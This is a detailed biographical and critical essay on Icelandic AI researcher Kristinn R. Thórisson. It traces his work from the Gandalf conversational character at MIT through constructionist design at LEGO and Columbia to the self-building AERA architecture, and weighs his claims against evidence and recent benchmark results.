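# Kristinn R. Thórisson: career from the MIT Media Lab to Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines

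## Early work and the MIT doctorate on machines that converse face to face

Kristinn R. Thórisson is an Icelandic researcher in artificial intelligence, a professor at Reykjavik University and the founding director of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. His aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including ones its designers did not foresee. He has held two nearly opposite views on how to build one. For some fifteen years he designed the parts of intelligent systems by hand and worked out how to join them. He then decided that this method could not produce general intelligence and turned to systems that build their own knowledge from a small start. He tried both methods on the same task, talking with a person face to face, so the two can be compared.

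Both views concern cognitive architecture, the overall design of a system that combines perception, memory, decision and action. A machine can have a good speech recogniser and a good store of facts but no workable way to use them together in time. On his university page, Thórisson argues that human-like thought probably depends on dozens or hundreds of operating principles, and he compares the mind to a car engine, which runs only when many mechanisms are closely coordinated. His doctoral work in the 1990s already reflects this view.

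### From control rooms to the Media Lab

Thórisson came to AI from psychology. His doctoral thesis, *Communicative Humanoids* (Thórisson, 1996), lists a BA in cognitive psychology from the University of Iceland (1987) and an MS in engineering psychology, the study of how people operate machines, from the Florida Institute of Technology (1990).

The evidence for Thórisson's jobs in those years is his own list, *Selected Publications & Presentations*, which shows what he worked on but not what came of it. In 1989 he and J. A. Molino wrote two reports to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center on how people handle a telerobot (a robot that someone steers from a distance). In a third report that year, he, Molino and two colleagues examined the differences between a simulator and the real Unit 1 control room at the D.C. Cook nuclear power plant. In 1990 he co-wrote an internal memorandum for the human-factors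 department of the computer maker Wang, and a paper on the demand synthetic speech places on the short-term memory of old and young listeners.

After these jobs, in which the person had to adapt to the machine, he worked at the MIT Media Lab on making computers adapt to people. With Richard Bolt and David Koons he published a 1992 paper on "multimodal" dialogue, in which the computer takes in several kinds of input at once, and with Koons and Carlton Sparrell a 1993 chapter on combining speech, gaze and hand gestures. When someone says "that one", for example, the system can't tell what they mean from the words alone and must also detect where they are pointing or looking.

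These systems did not give the computer a body, and in his thesis Thórisson counts his own 1992 work among the studies that had ignored the question. He then built a pilot character, J.Jr., which responded to a person's gestures, gaze and intonation with glances, turn-taking signals and the small noises that listeners make. He found that it sensed too little, had too few behaviours, could not combine quick reactions with slower thought, and was hard to expand. In the 1995 paper *Computational Characteristics of Multimodal Dialogue*, he argued that a conversing system needs a layered design with both reactive and reflective behaviour.

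Justine Cassell, then an assistant professor at MIT, was the thesis's only adviser. Pattie Maes of MIT and Steve Whittaker of AT&T Bell Laboratories were its readers. Bolt had no formal role on the committee, though Thórisson thanks him for his early support.

### How Gandalf and Ymir worked

Thórisson opens the thesis with three seconds of ordinary talk that Charles Goodwin transcribed in 1981. The listener returns a glance, nods and starts to speak, each within a second of the speaker's cue, but she has about 1.4 seconds to form a reply to what the speaker said. A machine that joins in has to produce these quick reactions while also working on the slower reply. It also has to manage turn-taking, the way speakers signal and judge whose turn it is to speak.

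Thórisson uses the term "communicative humanoid" for a computer character or robot that converses face to face, with speech, gaze, gesture and facial expression. His first was Gandalf, a cartoon face and hand on a small monitor beside a large screen showing the solar system. A user could ask about the planets or ask to fly to one. The user wore a microphone, an eye tracker and a jacket with magnetic sensors, which the software used to track the direction of the eyes, head and trunk, the position of the hands, and pauses and pitch changes in the voice. A speech recogniser identified words from a vocabulary of about 100. The system ran on eight networked computers.

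The architecture behind the character was Ymir, which Thórisson named after a giant of Norse myth. Thórisson (1999), in *A Mind Model for Multimodal Communicative Creatures & Humanoids*, describes three layers that run in parallel and differ mainly in how long they may take:

- The reactive layer completes a cycle from perception to action two to ten times a second. Its modules register simple facts, such as a voice or a raised hand, and request glances and blinks. Here the right moment matters more than the exact choice of action.
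- The process control layer runs once or twice a second. Its modules track whose turn it is and handle matters such as when to greet someone or when to show confusion.
- The content layer takes a second or more. It holds one body of knowledge about dialogue and another about the solar system, and it works out what the user meant and what to answer.

Gandalf had roughly 150 modules, and connecting each one directly to every other module that needed its results would have made later changes difficult. Thórisson instead had the modules post time-stamped results to shared "blackboards" that other modules could read.

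He also separated the decision to act from the form of the action. One module, for example, requests a head turn toward the user, but only if the user is speaking, facing the character and looking at it, and the character is not in the middle of a task. The request goes to an action scheduler, which picks the movements. The usual way to acknowledge something is to say "yes", but a nod may be better if the user is still talking, and the scheduler may fall back on speech if the head is already moving. The scheduler handles requests from the reactive layer first. Because a late nod can be worse than none, each request has an expiry time, after which the scheduler drops it. For the head turn, this is 700 milliseconds.

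A trace in the 1999 paper records one exchange almost step by step. A user points at the large screen and asks, "Is that Jupiter?" Within 60 milliseconds of the first word, the system has registered the pointing arm, the voice and the user's claim to the turn. At 210 milliseconds the character yields the turn, and by 450 it has begun to look at the user. The user stops speaking at about 520, and at 690 the character starts to shift its gaze toward the screen.

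The character takes the turn at 1,310 milliseconds, before the speech recogniser has delivered any words, which arrive 200 milliseconds later. The character signals that it is about to speak, and its answer is ready at 1,860 milliseconds. It then blinks and hesitates, turns toward the planet at 2,100 milliseconds, and begins to say "No, that is Saturn" at 2,390.

So the character acted first as a listener and then as the next speaker before it had any content to work with. An interface that waits for complete input before responding, which Thórisson calls a "vending-machine" interface, would have stayed still for more than two seconds. The separation also helped when recognition failed, because the system had still registered that someone had spoken, so the character could look puzzled and apologise.

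Thórisson compared Gandalf's speed with the Model Human Processor, an engineering model of human reaction times. Gandalf took 231 milliseconds for a full loop of perceiving, deciding and moving, close to the model's prediction of 240 milliseconds for people. He cautioned that Gandalf's perception modules did simpler work than human perception does, and that its speech recogniser needed 1.5 to 2 seconds. People also often change speakers with no gap, which takes prediction as well as fast reactions.

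### The feedback experiment

Thórisson and Cassell tested whether speech alone carries everything a conversation requires, to see if the machinery for glances and nods was justified. They called the behaviours that manage a conversation "envelope feedback" and compared them with emotional expression, which many designers at the time thought a computer face should provide. *Why Put an Agent in a Human Body* (Thórisson and Cassell, 1996) gave a first account, and *The Power of a Nod and a Glance* (Cassell and Thórisson, 1999) made the case for envelope feedback in a journal. The figures here are from the thesis.

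Twelve volunteers aged 22 to 37, all inexperienced with computers, talked to three characters for seven to ten minutes each. One character only answered questions and followed commands. Another did the same but also smiled, and looked confused when it failed to understand. The third had no emotional expressions but looked at the user or the screen at the right times, signalled turns, gestured while speaking, acknowledged requests, blinked and drummed its fingers. Thórisson rotated the three faces so that each appeared equally often with each type of behaviour. Two people scored the videotapes without knowing which type they were watching, and the volunteers filled in questionnaires.

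| Measure (mean) | Content only | Content and emotion | Content and envelope feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's contributions for each one by the character | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Rating of the character | 44.83 | 40.67 | 46.83 |
| Helpfulness | 3.02 | 3.23 | 3.85 |

A lower figure in the top row means a more efficient conversation, with less repetition by the user. Envelope feedback did better than the average of the other two conditions on all three measures, with one-tailed p-values below .016, .003 and .002. Emotional expressions made no significant difference compared with content alone.

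The most striking result, to my reader's eye or anyone's, is in the questionnaire's smaller items.

Volunteers gave the character with envelope feedback, such as well-timed glances, 7.25 out of 10 for understanding language, against 6.67 for the other two, and 7.91 for using it, against 6.83. One volunteer said that Roland, a character without this feedback, "seemed totally stoned". All three characters had the same speech recogniser and the same knowledge of the planets, so the feedback apparently made people think the machine understood more than it did.

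The results contradicted two of the eight hypotheses. Thórisson had predicted fewer hesitations and less overlapping speech with envelope feedback, but he found more of both. The reversal for hesitations was statistically a little stronger (t = 2.86) than the gain in efficiency (t = 2.49). He favored the explanation that people slipped into a natural style of conversation that the character's limited perception could not follow. This is plausible and fits his observation that people gestured more in this condition, but he did not test it. The 1996 conference abstract reports its two main hypotheses as confirmed and omits the hesitations and overlaps.

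The experiment had only twelve participants, and Thórisson ran the sessions himself. It compared a whole set of conversational behaviours with just a smile and a puzzled look, so it cannot show which of the behaviours mattered or whether richer emotional expression would have done better. It also had no condition without a face. Thórisson's reason, a fair one, was that the conventions of face-to-face talk make no sense without two bodies present. Without that condition, though, the experiment supports a narrower claim than the conference title suggests, namely that if a talking computer has a face, its gaze and nods should follow the conversation. It did not test whether the computer should have a face at all.

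### What building by hand took

The thesis supports the view that conversation depends on many mechanisms that work together in real time, and that a designer can specify them one by one. Thórisson took most of Gandalf's rules from published research on human conversation, restating findings about gaze or pauses as conditions that a module could check. Once Ymir was in place, he needed only three to five weeks to build a minimal set of modules for the character.

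Parts of Gandalf were hard to build and debug. At one stage the turn-taking rules made it flip back and forth between taking the turn and giving it up. The fault spoiled its behaviour for days, until Thórisson replayed recorded data through a visualisation tool and fixed it in under two hours. A single module that reported unrecognised speech took about five days, because it worked only under a narrow combination of conditions. He thought it might have been nearly impossible to build without the tool. Gandalf had only about 100 words and one topic, so these difficulties hint at how much work a much larger system would take.

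The actor Alan Alda tried the system during a visit from the television series *Scientific American Frontiers*, and it handled his request to hear more about Mars. Thórisson estimated, however, that its limits usually became obvious within one to three minutes. *Close relations* (1997), a report on the project in the magazine *Down To Earth*, also cautioned that Gandalf could not yet do everything promised in its description.

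In 1999 Thórisson expected that Ymir's modular structure would allow more abilities to be added without losing simplicity or speed. He listed better intonation, recognition of facial expressions and larger knowledge bases as the obvious next steps. He said learning was also missing, and was relatively optimistic that the architecture could help in exploring it. Gandalf did not learn from the people it talked to, so when it misinterpreted a pause, it kept misinterpreting similar pauses until Thórisson changed the rule.

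## Companies, university teaching and the case for assembling minds by hand

Between his doctorate in 1996 and his move to Reykjavik University in 2004, Thórisson worked mostly in companies. There he had to build characters with artists, animators and programmers, many of whom knew little about AI, so he needed a way for such a group to put a complex system together. He called his approach constructionist AI, in which people design a system's parts and assemble them by hand.

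### LEGO, Soliloquy and consulting

By 1997 Thórisson was at LEGO in Denmark, where he co-directed the "Wizard Group" of LEGO Digital. *Inside the LEGO Group's Secretive Strategic Product Unit Darwin* (Crecente, 2021) describes the group as the research arm of a costly digital unit that grew from six people to about 100. LEGO halved the unit's staff in 1998 and closed the unit in 1999.

*Connected Worlds*, a 1997 white paper Thórisson wrote for the unit, proposed that children should be able to build minds the way they build houses. A child would connect a vision module to a decision module to make a character's brain, and then connect characters into a society. The studs on a LEGO brick let almost any brick fit almost any other, and Thórisson wanted an equivalent for perception, memory and planning, though he warned that it might be hard to find. He also wrote that precursors of a LEGO-like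 model of the mind already existed, presumably referring to Ymir, his own architecture for Gandalf.

The group built part of this vision, a virtual castle that visitors entered through a desktop computer or with tracking equipment and display glasses. Bryson and Thórisson, in *Dragons, Bats & Evil Knights* (2000), describe the architecture of its characters, which combined Ymir with Edmund, a planning system by Joanna Bryson of MIT. Ymir handled speech, gesture and timing, while Edmund chose actions from ranked lists. The list for a character that wants to drink from a chalice runs roughly like this:

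1. If the chalice is at your lips, you have finished.
2. If you are holding it, drink.
3. If you can see it, grasp it.
4. If you want it, look for it.

The character carries out the highest item whose condition holds. If someone hands it the chalice during the search, it drinks at once, and if it drops the chalice, it tries to grasp it again.

The designers gave each character three to five goals, some of which conflicted, so that the castle would stay lively even if the visitor did nothing. A witch circled the castle looking for intruders, landed near any she found, and fled from bats. Puff, a talking green dragon, told short stories on request.

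The worst problems arose at the boundary between the characters and the virtual world. The animators worked slowly, and their files were incompatible with the real-time graphics. One programmer then used Ymir's action scheduler to build all of Puff's movements in two days, though they were less elegant than the animators' work. Puff's voice came from a separate computer, which made it hard to synchronize with its mouth movements.

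Thórisson was later vice president of engineering at Soliloquy, where he led the development of online programs that used ordinary language to help customers of CNET and Buy.com. A journal article on that work appeared in September 2000. He also consulted for British Telecom and NASA. His publication list does not date the consulting, but it includes lectures at British Telecom's research laboratories in July 1998 and November 1999. The only reports to NASA it lists are from 1989. He taught AI courses at KTH in Stockholm and at Columbia University in New York.

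### Radar Networks and Twine

Thórisson started Radar Networks with the entrepreneur Nova Spivack and was its chief technology officer in 2002–03. On his university page, he calls himself a co-founder and credits himself, Spivack and Jim Wissner with inventing the technology behind the company's website, Twine. In a company notice, Radar Networks (2006) named only Spivack as founder and gave the founding year as 2003. Thórisson published papers on the technology with Spivack and Wissner in 2009 and 2010, which supports his claim to have co-invented it.

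His page places the company in San Francisco, whereas IIIM's *People* page calls it "his NY startup". In December 2003, a blogger wrote in *Minding the Planet* that the company was "just moving to Silicon Valley". The 2006 notice gives San Francisco as its headquarters, and MIT Technology Review's *The Semantic Web Goes Mainstream* (2007) also calls it a San Francisco startup. So San Francisco was its base when it launched Twine. The company may well have spent its first months in New York, when Thórisson was also working with students at Columbia, but the blogger did not say which city it was leaving.

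IIIM also gives the wrong date, 2008, for the investment by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Radar Networks already listed Allen's firm Vulcan Capital as a backer in August 2006. The later date may come from a $13 million funding round that, according to Thórisson's press list at Reykjavik University, Wired and CNET covered in February 2008.

The "semantic web" is a plan to add machine-readable descriptions to web content. People can read on a web page that Gandalf was built at the MIT Media Lab, but a simple program processes the sentence only as a string of letters. Semantic-web software stores the same fact as a "triple" of two things and the relation between them, such as "Gandalf", "was built at" and "MIT Media Lab". An ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things and relations that exist, specifies that Gandalf is a computer character and the MIT Media Lab is a laboratory.

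Wissner and Spivack (2009), in *Case Study*, explain how Twine used these ideas. Users saved web pages, emails and documents to shared topic collections. The software picked out the names in them, added tags and linked each item to related ones. Because Twine stored everything as triples, developers could add a new kind of content while the site was running, without redesigning the database. But storing triples put billions of rows into a few long tables, which made searches complex. The company had to add specialised tables to regain speed.

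Twine opened to the public in October 2008 and had nearly a million visitors a month by March 2009. Evri acquired Radar Networks in 2010. Thórisson calls Twine the first large-scale semantic-web site, while MIT Technology Review described it more cautiously as one of the first commercial applications to use the new standards.

### The Constructionist Design Methodology

Radar Networks used a shared format to combine data from many sources. At Columbia, Thórisson similarly used shared messages to combine programs written by different people. *Constructionist Design Methodology for Interactive Intelligences* (Thórisson, Benko and colleagues, 2004) sets out the method and describes a test of it on a character called Mirage.

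They assumed that a suitable combination of interacting modules can model the mind, and they cited the remark of Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, that the brain is "a hack". They also set a rule for saving work, which was to write new software only for the part that is the point of the project and to use existing programs for everything else. The method has nine steps:

1. Define the goals of the project.
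2. Write short scenes of a person using the system, and work out from them what it must be able to do.
3. Divide the system into five to ten modules for perception, decision or action. Look for existing software, and define the messages that the modules will exchange.
4. Walk through each scene on paper, checking the route and timing of every message.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as necessary.
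6. Give each module a lead developer and, if possible, a second person in support.
7. Connect dummy modules that only print or send prepared messages, to expose mismatches early.
8. Build the modules in full, and keep testing them together.
9. Let a group of people use the system, and tune it.

Thórisson and colleagues warn that teams often skip the seventh step and then run into the same problems later, when there is less time to fix them.

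The modules communicate through blackboards, as Gandalf's did, and each receives the types of message it subscribes to. The new method treats messages and modules as equally important. Each message should, where possible, contain all the data the receiving module needs, so that modules store little data and developers can follow the system's behaviour by reading the messages.

For Mirage the team used Psyclone, a commercial platform from Communicative Machines that carries such messages between programs on different computers. Thórisson worked with the company for several years. It was based in Edinburgh, according to *A Framework for A.I. Integration*, a 2005 report by Thórisson, List and colleagues. The report describes integration as one of the most serious practical obstacles to progress in AI. That year he and three colleagues introduced "whiteboards", which are blackboards that schedule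 the delivery of messages and can carry continuous streams of data.

### Mirage

Mirage was a ghost-like figure that appeared to stand in a real room at Columbia. The user saw him through partly transparent glasses, and sensors tracked the user's head and right hand. He could walk around the furniture because the system had a detailed 3-D model of the room. He greeted anyone who spoke his name or came within a metre, and he read out news summaries from Columbia's Newsblaster system on request.

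A user could also point at an object and ask what it was. The speech recogniser posted the words, and a perception module inside the graphics software listed the objects that the hand was pointing towards at that moment. A second perception module matched the words to the objects by their time stamps. The decision module chose an answer, and a scheduler coordinated the voice with the movements of the body.

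Five students, one undergraduate and four in the second year of a master's degree, built the system in nine weeks. Thórisson and colleagues estimate the total work at two person-months. None of the students was specialising in AI or had built an interactive system of this size before. By the end of the semester, every module except speech recognition worked as planned.

The two months, very little for a system of this kind, went mainly into joining parts together. The tracking system, the model of the room, Newsblaster, the speech recogniser and the speech synthesiser already existed. The two speech programs were the weakest parts. The students did not have time to tune the recogniser properly, and visitors could hardly understand the synthesiser in a noisy room. The team also did little tuning of the whole system and left out some planned abilities. No experiment like the one with Gandalf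 measured how well people could converse with Mirage.

### The Honda robot

Thórisson next applied this approach to ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot. In January 2006 he lectured at Honda Research Institute USA on using Psyclone in the robot. A 2007 paper described the software that passes messages between ASIMO's programs, and a 2009 paper described the Cognitive Map, an architecture for the robot's interaction with people. Victor Ng-Thow-Hing was the first author of both.

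According to Thórisson, the Cognitive Map enabled ASIMO to play board games with children, and a picture on his page shows a card game. To play such a game, a robot has to perceive the cards and the other players and adapt its moves to theirs, so separate programs have to share information during the game.

According to IIIM's biography, Thórisson "created a cognitive architecture" for ASIMO. He claims less himself, writing that he collaborated on it with Honda's researchers and Communicative Machines. The author lists fit his account, since he is second of five on the architecture paper and third of five on the other. His lecture links him most clearly to the use of Psyclone to connect the robot's software.

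### The argument for assembly and its limit

The best argument for this approach is that some faults, such as a result that arrives too late for the conversation, appear only in a complete system. Researchers who study one mental ability at a time can miss such faults, and if they also write every program from scratch, they may never get to test a complete system. With the constructionist method, even beginners can have a whole system running within weeks and then study each part as it works within that system.

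Some support for this comes from outside Thórisson's group. He and his colleagues cite a project by Maxwell and colleagues (2001), in which ten undergraduates used a similar message-passing design to build three interactive robots in eight weeks. Thórisson, Jonsdottir and Nivel (2008) wrote in *Methods for Complex Single-Mind Architecture Designs* that developers had used the constructionist method for several interactive systems.

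Thórisson and colleagues acknowledge that Mirage may have been too simple to reveal a sharp rise in difficulty that would come with a model of the mind ten or a hundred times more complex. They say they cannot rule this out, but they point to the LEGO world and the Soliloquy system as larger successes with earlier versions of the method.

In both cases, though, the characters and sales programs still had narrow tasks, and the larger scale was in the virtual world or the number of customers. No one compared the Columbia students with a similar team that worked without the method, so the project's speed may owe as much to the ready-made software as to the nine steps.

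The projects also show how much people using the method must decide and build themselves. The Columbia team disagreed about whether perception should belong to the virtual world or form a separate module. They put the speech synthesiser in the part of the system that ran the body because this made synchronisation easier, although they thought some of its knowledge belonged in the mind. Mirage could connect a pointing hand with a spoken question only because the team had written a module to do this. For him to understand nods as well, they would have had to write code to detect a nod, define a message for it and program the decision module to handle that message.

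At LEGO, Bryson and Thórisson had defended this dependence on designers. They argued that children take years to learn to play well, so designers should put in as much knowledge as they can from the start rather than expect artificial characters to develop such skills by themselves. That advice is sensible for a toy that a child will try for a few minutes, but much harder to follow for a machine that has to handle tasks its designers did not foresee. By 2009, in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson considered it unlikely that building by hand would lead to general intelligence.

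## Reykjavik University, CADIA and the change to systems that build their own knowledge

Thórisson joined Reykjavik University in 2004 or 2005. He lists a talk at its School of Computer Science in May 2004, and his technical reports for the university begin in 2005. In the same period he and Yngvi Björnsson founded the university's AI laboratory, the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA). Björnsson worked on game-playing programs, including some that must play a game whose rules they have just been given. Another colleague, Hannes Vilhjálmsson, worked on characters that converse. In 2006 Vilhjálmsson, Thórisson and six others proposed the Behavior Markup Language, a common notation for the speech and movements of such characters.

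At first Thórisson kept to the constructionist method and added learning to it. He and Gudny Jonsdottir built an artificial radio host, which they described in papers from 2008 and 2009. Unlike Gandalf, the radio host adjusted its timing during the conversation to avoid interruptions and awkward silences, and it adapted quickly to different speakers. In his 2009 keynote, Thórisson called it possibly the first system to learn politeness in conversation. But it could learn only through special modules its designers had written for turn-taking, and those modules could not take up a new subject or change their inputs in ways the programmers had not foreseen.

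### Why Thórisson gave up on hand-built design

The keynote's main argument concerns abilities that affect the whole mind, which Thórisson calls "transversal". Attention is one, because a system with too little time has to decide what every part of it should work on. Attention therefore can't be just another module beside vision and speech. Learning is also transversal, since a general learner must be able to improve any of its skills.

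The largest hand-built system that Thórisson's group had made contained just over 80 modules. Most were a few pages of code, but each needed particular data in a particular format. Some, such as speech recognisers, came from companies that did not let anyone alter them. A system like this can't reorganise itself, and people can write only so much of it. After a decade with the Constructionist Design Methodology, Thórisson judged that it was at best a linear improvement on standard methods.

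He drew his detailed examples from two of his own projects, the radio host and the architecture for Honda's ASIMO, and acknowledged that readers might question how far they generalise. He conceded that a small hand-built system might manage system-wide learning, but doubted whether anyone could maintain it as the system grew.

His alternative was constructivist AI, in which a system builds and revises its own knowledge and programs. Designers supply only a seed, meaning the small amount of code, goals and knowledge that the system starts from. Thórisson developed the argument in a full chapter, *A New Constructivist AI* (2012). The website Conscious Entities noted in *self assembly consciousness* (2010) that the original proposal named important features of such systems but did not explain in detail how to build one.

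Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* gives the fullest account of how he changed his mind. Thórisson had tried to extend his old methodology to machines that keep learning after they leave the laboratory, and could find no way to do it. He credits his collaboration with Eric Nivel, a researcher at CADIA, for the conclusion that all methods of that kind were "grossly insufficient". They decided that a self-building system would need some unusual properties:

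- Reflection means that the system can inspect its own operation. If a plan fails, it needs to find out which piece of knowledge was at fault.
- Its programs should consist of very small units, which Thórisson calls "pee-wee size". Each takes a predictable time to run, and the system can add or remove one without disturbing much else.
- Time has to be part of the programming language itself, because a correct answer can come too late. Thórisson notes that Lisp and Python allow reflection but do not give time this role.

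Nivel and Thórisson therefore designed their own language, Replicode, and with it AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. They developed AERA in HUMANOBS, a European Union project that Thórisson coordinated. According to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, EU funding ran from 2009 to 2012, and the partners included Communicative Machines, the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, and universities in Palermo and Madrid.

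### How AERA learns

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes the system. The system records each observation as a "fact" with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and the time interval in which it holds. Its knowledge of cause and effect consists of small models, each with two halves. In one model that the designers supplied, the left half is a command to move the hand and the right half is the hand's new position.

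AERA can use the same model in both directions. If it observes the left half, it predicts the right half, and if the right half is a goal, it makes the left half a subgoal. Simple equations inside the model calculate values such as where the hand will be and when. The 2013 version could learn only linear equations and had to approximate anything more complicated by combining them.

Learning starts with a surprise, either a goal that succeeds when no model predicted it or a prediction that fails. Suppose the system wants a cube to be in a certain place and the cube unexpectedly arrives there. AERA then works backwards:

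1. It goes through its recent observations and discards those that its existing models have already used.
2. It takes a remaining observation as a possible cause. If others overlapped with it in time, it combines them into one pattern.
3. It replaces particular values, such as this cube and this position, with variables, and looks for equations that connect them.
4. If something is still undetermined, it looks further back for an earlier condition.
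5. It adds the result as a new model with low initial reliability.

After a failed prediction, the new model specifies when the old one does not apply. A surprise usually produces several candidate models. AERA counts how often each model predicts correctly and eventually deletes the poor ones.

AERA never has time to run every job, so a scheduler ranks the waiting jobs by urgency and expected value and drops some of them. This scheduling serves as the system's attention mechanism. AERA has no separate planner or learning module either. It uses the same models to predict and plan, and it builds new models when events differ from what those models predicted. It can't rewrite its top-level goals or the program that runs the models.

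Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, a co-author, had earlier proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that can rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are extremely hard to find, and nobody had built a complete Gödel machine. AERA instead makes many small changes and drops those that work badly. In a talk, Steunebrink (2017) described these changes as additive, tentative and revertible. The approach relies on informative experience, and Nivel and colleagues concede that the changes would be useless in a deceptive environment.

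### The recycling interviews

S1, the first agent the team built with AERA, had to learn conversation by watching people talk. Two people sat at separate computers and saw each other as animated figures across a virtual table. While one interviewed the other, S1 received their tracked movements, the recognised words, and the pitch and pauses of their voices. It then took over as either interviewer or interviewee.

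In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move objects, with requests such as "take a blue cube" and "put it there", and the other person obeyed in silence. In the second, they discussed what a can, bottles, a box, a newspaper and a wooden cube were made of and how to recycle them. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) gives the length of the test recordings, and the 2013 report gives the number of turns.

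| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on the table | 5 | 6 |
| Vocabulary | about 12 words | 100 words |
| Observation time | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Test recordings | about 10 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Errors by S1 | 0 | 0 |

The seed for the first experiment contained four commands (move hand, grab, release and point at), categories for objects, colours, roles and speech, and models of what the commands do. It also contained a few goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which counted as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question. For the second experiment, the team added rewards for speaking and for getting the other person to speak, but still gave S1 no grammar.

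S1 learned to connect "it" with the object most relevant to its current goals and "there" with a pointing hand, a link that Mirage's builders had programmed manually. S1 also learned that it could get an object moved by asking someone else to move it, knowledge that its seed did not contain.

S1 had seen an interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview, when time was running out. In one test, S1 was the interviewer, and the interviewee deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never encountered. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted. This is better evidence of generalisation than the error count, because a system that merely replayed what it had seen would have had no reason to interrupt so early.

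The evaluation was weak in other ways. The people in the interviews were two of the system's developers, and S1 then talked with one of them. Members of the project also judged the results, first by inspecting the videos and then with "t-pattern" analysis, which searches for events that recur in the same order with similar timing. Gudberg Jonsson, a co-author from the University of Iceland's Human Behavior Laboratory, had used the method on Gandalf. The analysis of S1 showed that its timing resembled that of people and that its pace was much closer to theirs than Gandalf's had been. People still produced more complex patterns, and S1 took turns slightly more slowly than they did in the recycling interview.

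Unlike Gandalf, S1 was not tested with outside volunteers. Nivel and colleagues argue that its skills would carry over to interactions with other people, since the developers were not actors and followed no script.

S1 also depended on hand-built parts. Existing software recognised the words, and the team restricted its output to the 100 allowed ones because it made so many errors. S1 itself was given no word list, but its input had already been filtered through one. The developers also spoke with almost no mistakes, and the team expected that faulty language would have pushed the observation time well above 20 hours.

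Nivel and colleagues wrote that it was too early to claim the method would scale. Observation time rose 480-fold between the experiments, while the vocabulary grew about eightfold. They attributed the larger increase in observation time to the many ways the longer sentences could combine words. S1 also made limited use of reflection. It could learn from the successes and failures of its own models, but the team had not yet used AERA's ability to model and control its wider operation.

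### Collaborators, funding and prizes

Nivel was first author of the main AERA reports and the Replicode reports. Helgi Helgason worked on attention, the subject of his 2013 doctorate at Reykjavik University. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA worked on how a system with limited resources can improve itself. Pei Wang, who built a reasoning system called NARS, supplied the definition of intelligence that the AERA team adopted: "To adapt with insufficient knowledge and limited resources". Nivel and colleagues considered NARS better than AERA at abstraction but worse at handling time.

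Jordi Bieger studied how to teach and evaluate artificial learners. Leonard Eberding worked on task analysis and on SAGE, a platform for testing different kinds of learners. Arash Sheikhlar completed his doctorate in 2024 with a thesis on how a machine can generalise causal knowledge. Jeff Thompson co-wrote papers on analogy, planning and explanation. Cisco Systems has funded AERA since 2019, and Hugo Latapie of Cisco co-wrote two 2023 papers, one on machines that explain themselves and one on the unsustainability of deep neural networks.

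By 2022 Nivel and Steunebrink, both from the original team, were working on a different design with Jerry Swan. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) rejected both the idea that language models had made AGI imminent and the idea that general intelligence can't exist.

Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson won a Kurzweil prize in 2012 for a paper on attention. *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, by Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues including Thórisson, won another in 2013. The 2014 paper on S1 received an outstanding paper award at its conference. Thórisson also lists AGI Society best-paper awards for two 2024 papers, one with Eberding and Thompson on planning and explanation and the other with Sheikhlar on causal generalisation. He co-founded that society, so the 2024 awards mainly show his standing among researchers who already share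 his aim.

### The dispute over trained networks

Many researchers expect general ability to come from large neural networks. Thórisson's original complaint about hand-written software doesn't fit these networks well, because they acquire most of their knowledge in training. In the 2014 interview he nevertheless counted them as constructionist, along with every other existing approach. People still had to choose the tasks, define the inputs and outputs, and train the system for each new task. He compared faith in steady progress to a Gary Larson cartoon in which cows practise pole vaulting and expect to be ready for the moon soon.

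His more specific objections begin with causation. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm, but a system that has learned only this correlation can't work out that pushing the needle up won't prevent the storm. Thórisson and Minsky (2022) argue in *The Future of AI Research* that general intelligence must combine causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development. Henry Minsky, the co-author, is a co-founder of the company Leela AI and the son of Marvin Minsky. In remarks reproduced in IIIM's *Computer Weekly* notice, Thórisson says that deep networks "cannot reliably separate spurious correlation from causally-dependent correlation" and so can't tell us when they are making things up.

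He also requires cumulative learning, which keeps adding new knowledge to old without destroying existing skills. Thórisson and Talbot (2018), in *Cumulative Learning With Causal Relational Models*, describe a learner that improves in small, frequent steps until it covers a wide range of tasks. Most large neural networks learn mainly before release, and further training can damage skills they already have. In a 2021 paper, Thórisson added explanation as a requirement, arguing that a machine that teaches itself has to work out how the parts of a phenomenon are related and inspect how it reached its earlier conclusions.

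These requirements are plausible, but AERA's demonstrations do little to establish them. OpenAERA claims that agents built with AERA "excel at handling novelty", but S1 mostly dealt with the same topic, objects and people that it had observed. S1 also did not fully solve the problem of causation. It learned by watching rather than by experimenting, and Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that it had difficulty with hidden causes. Air pressure is the hidden cause in the barometer example.

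Trained networks have meanwhile become much better at unfamiliar tasks. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve all of them and that frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

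Such scores measure one of Thórisson's central criteria, the ability to handle tasks the designers did not foresee. They also give some evidence of how a system handles cause and effect, because a player has to find out what its actions do. I would not expect a system that handled cause and effect very badly to score this well, whatever form its knowledge takes.

The scores are much weaker evidence of cumulative learning, since a model can solve each environment without keeping anything for the next. The model also doesn't have to explain its choices.

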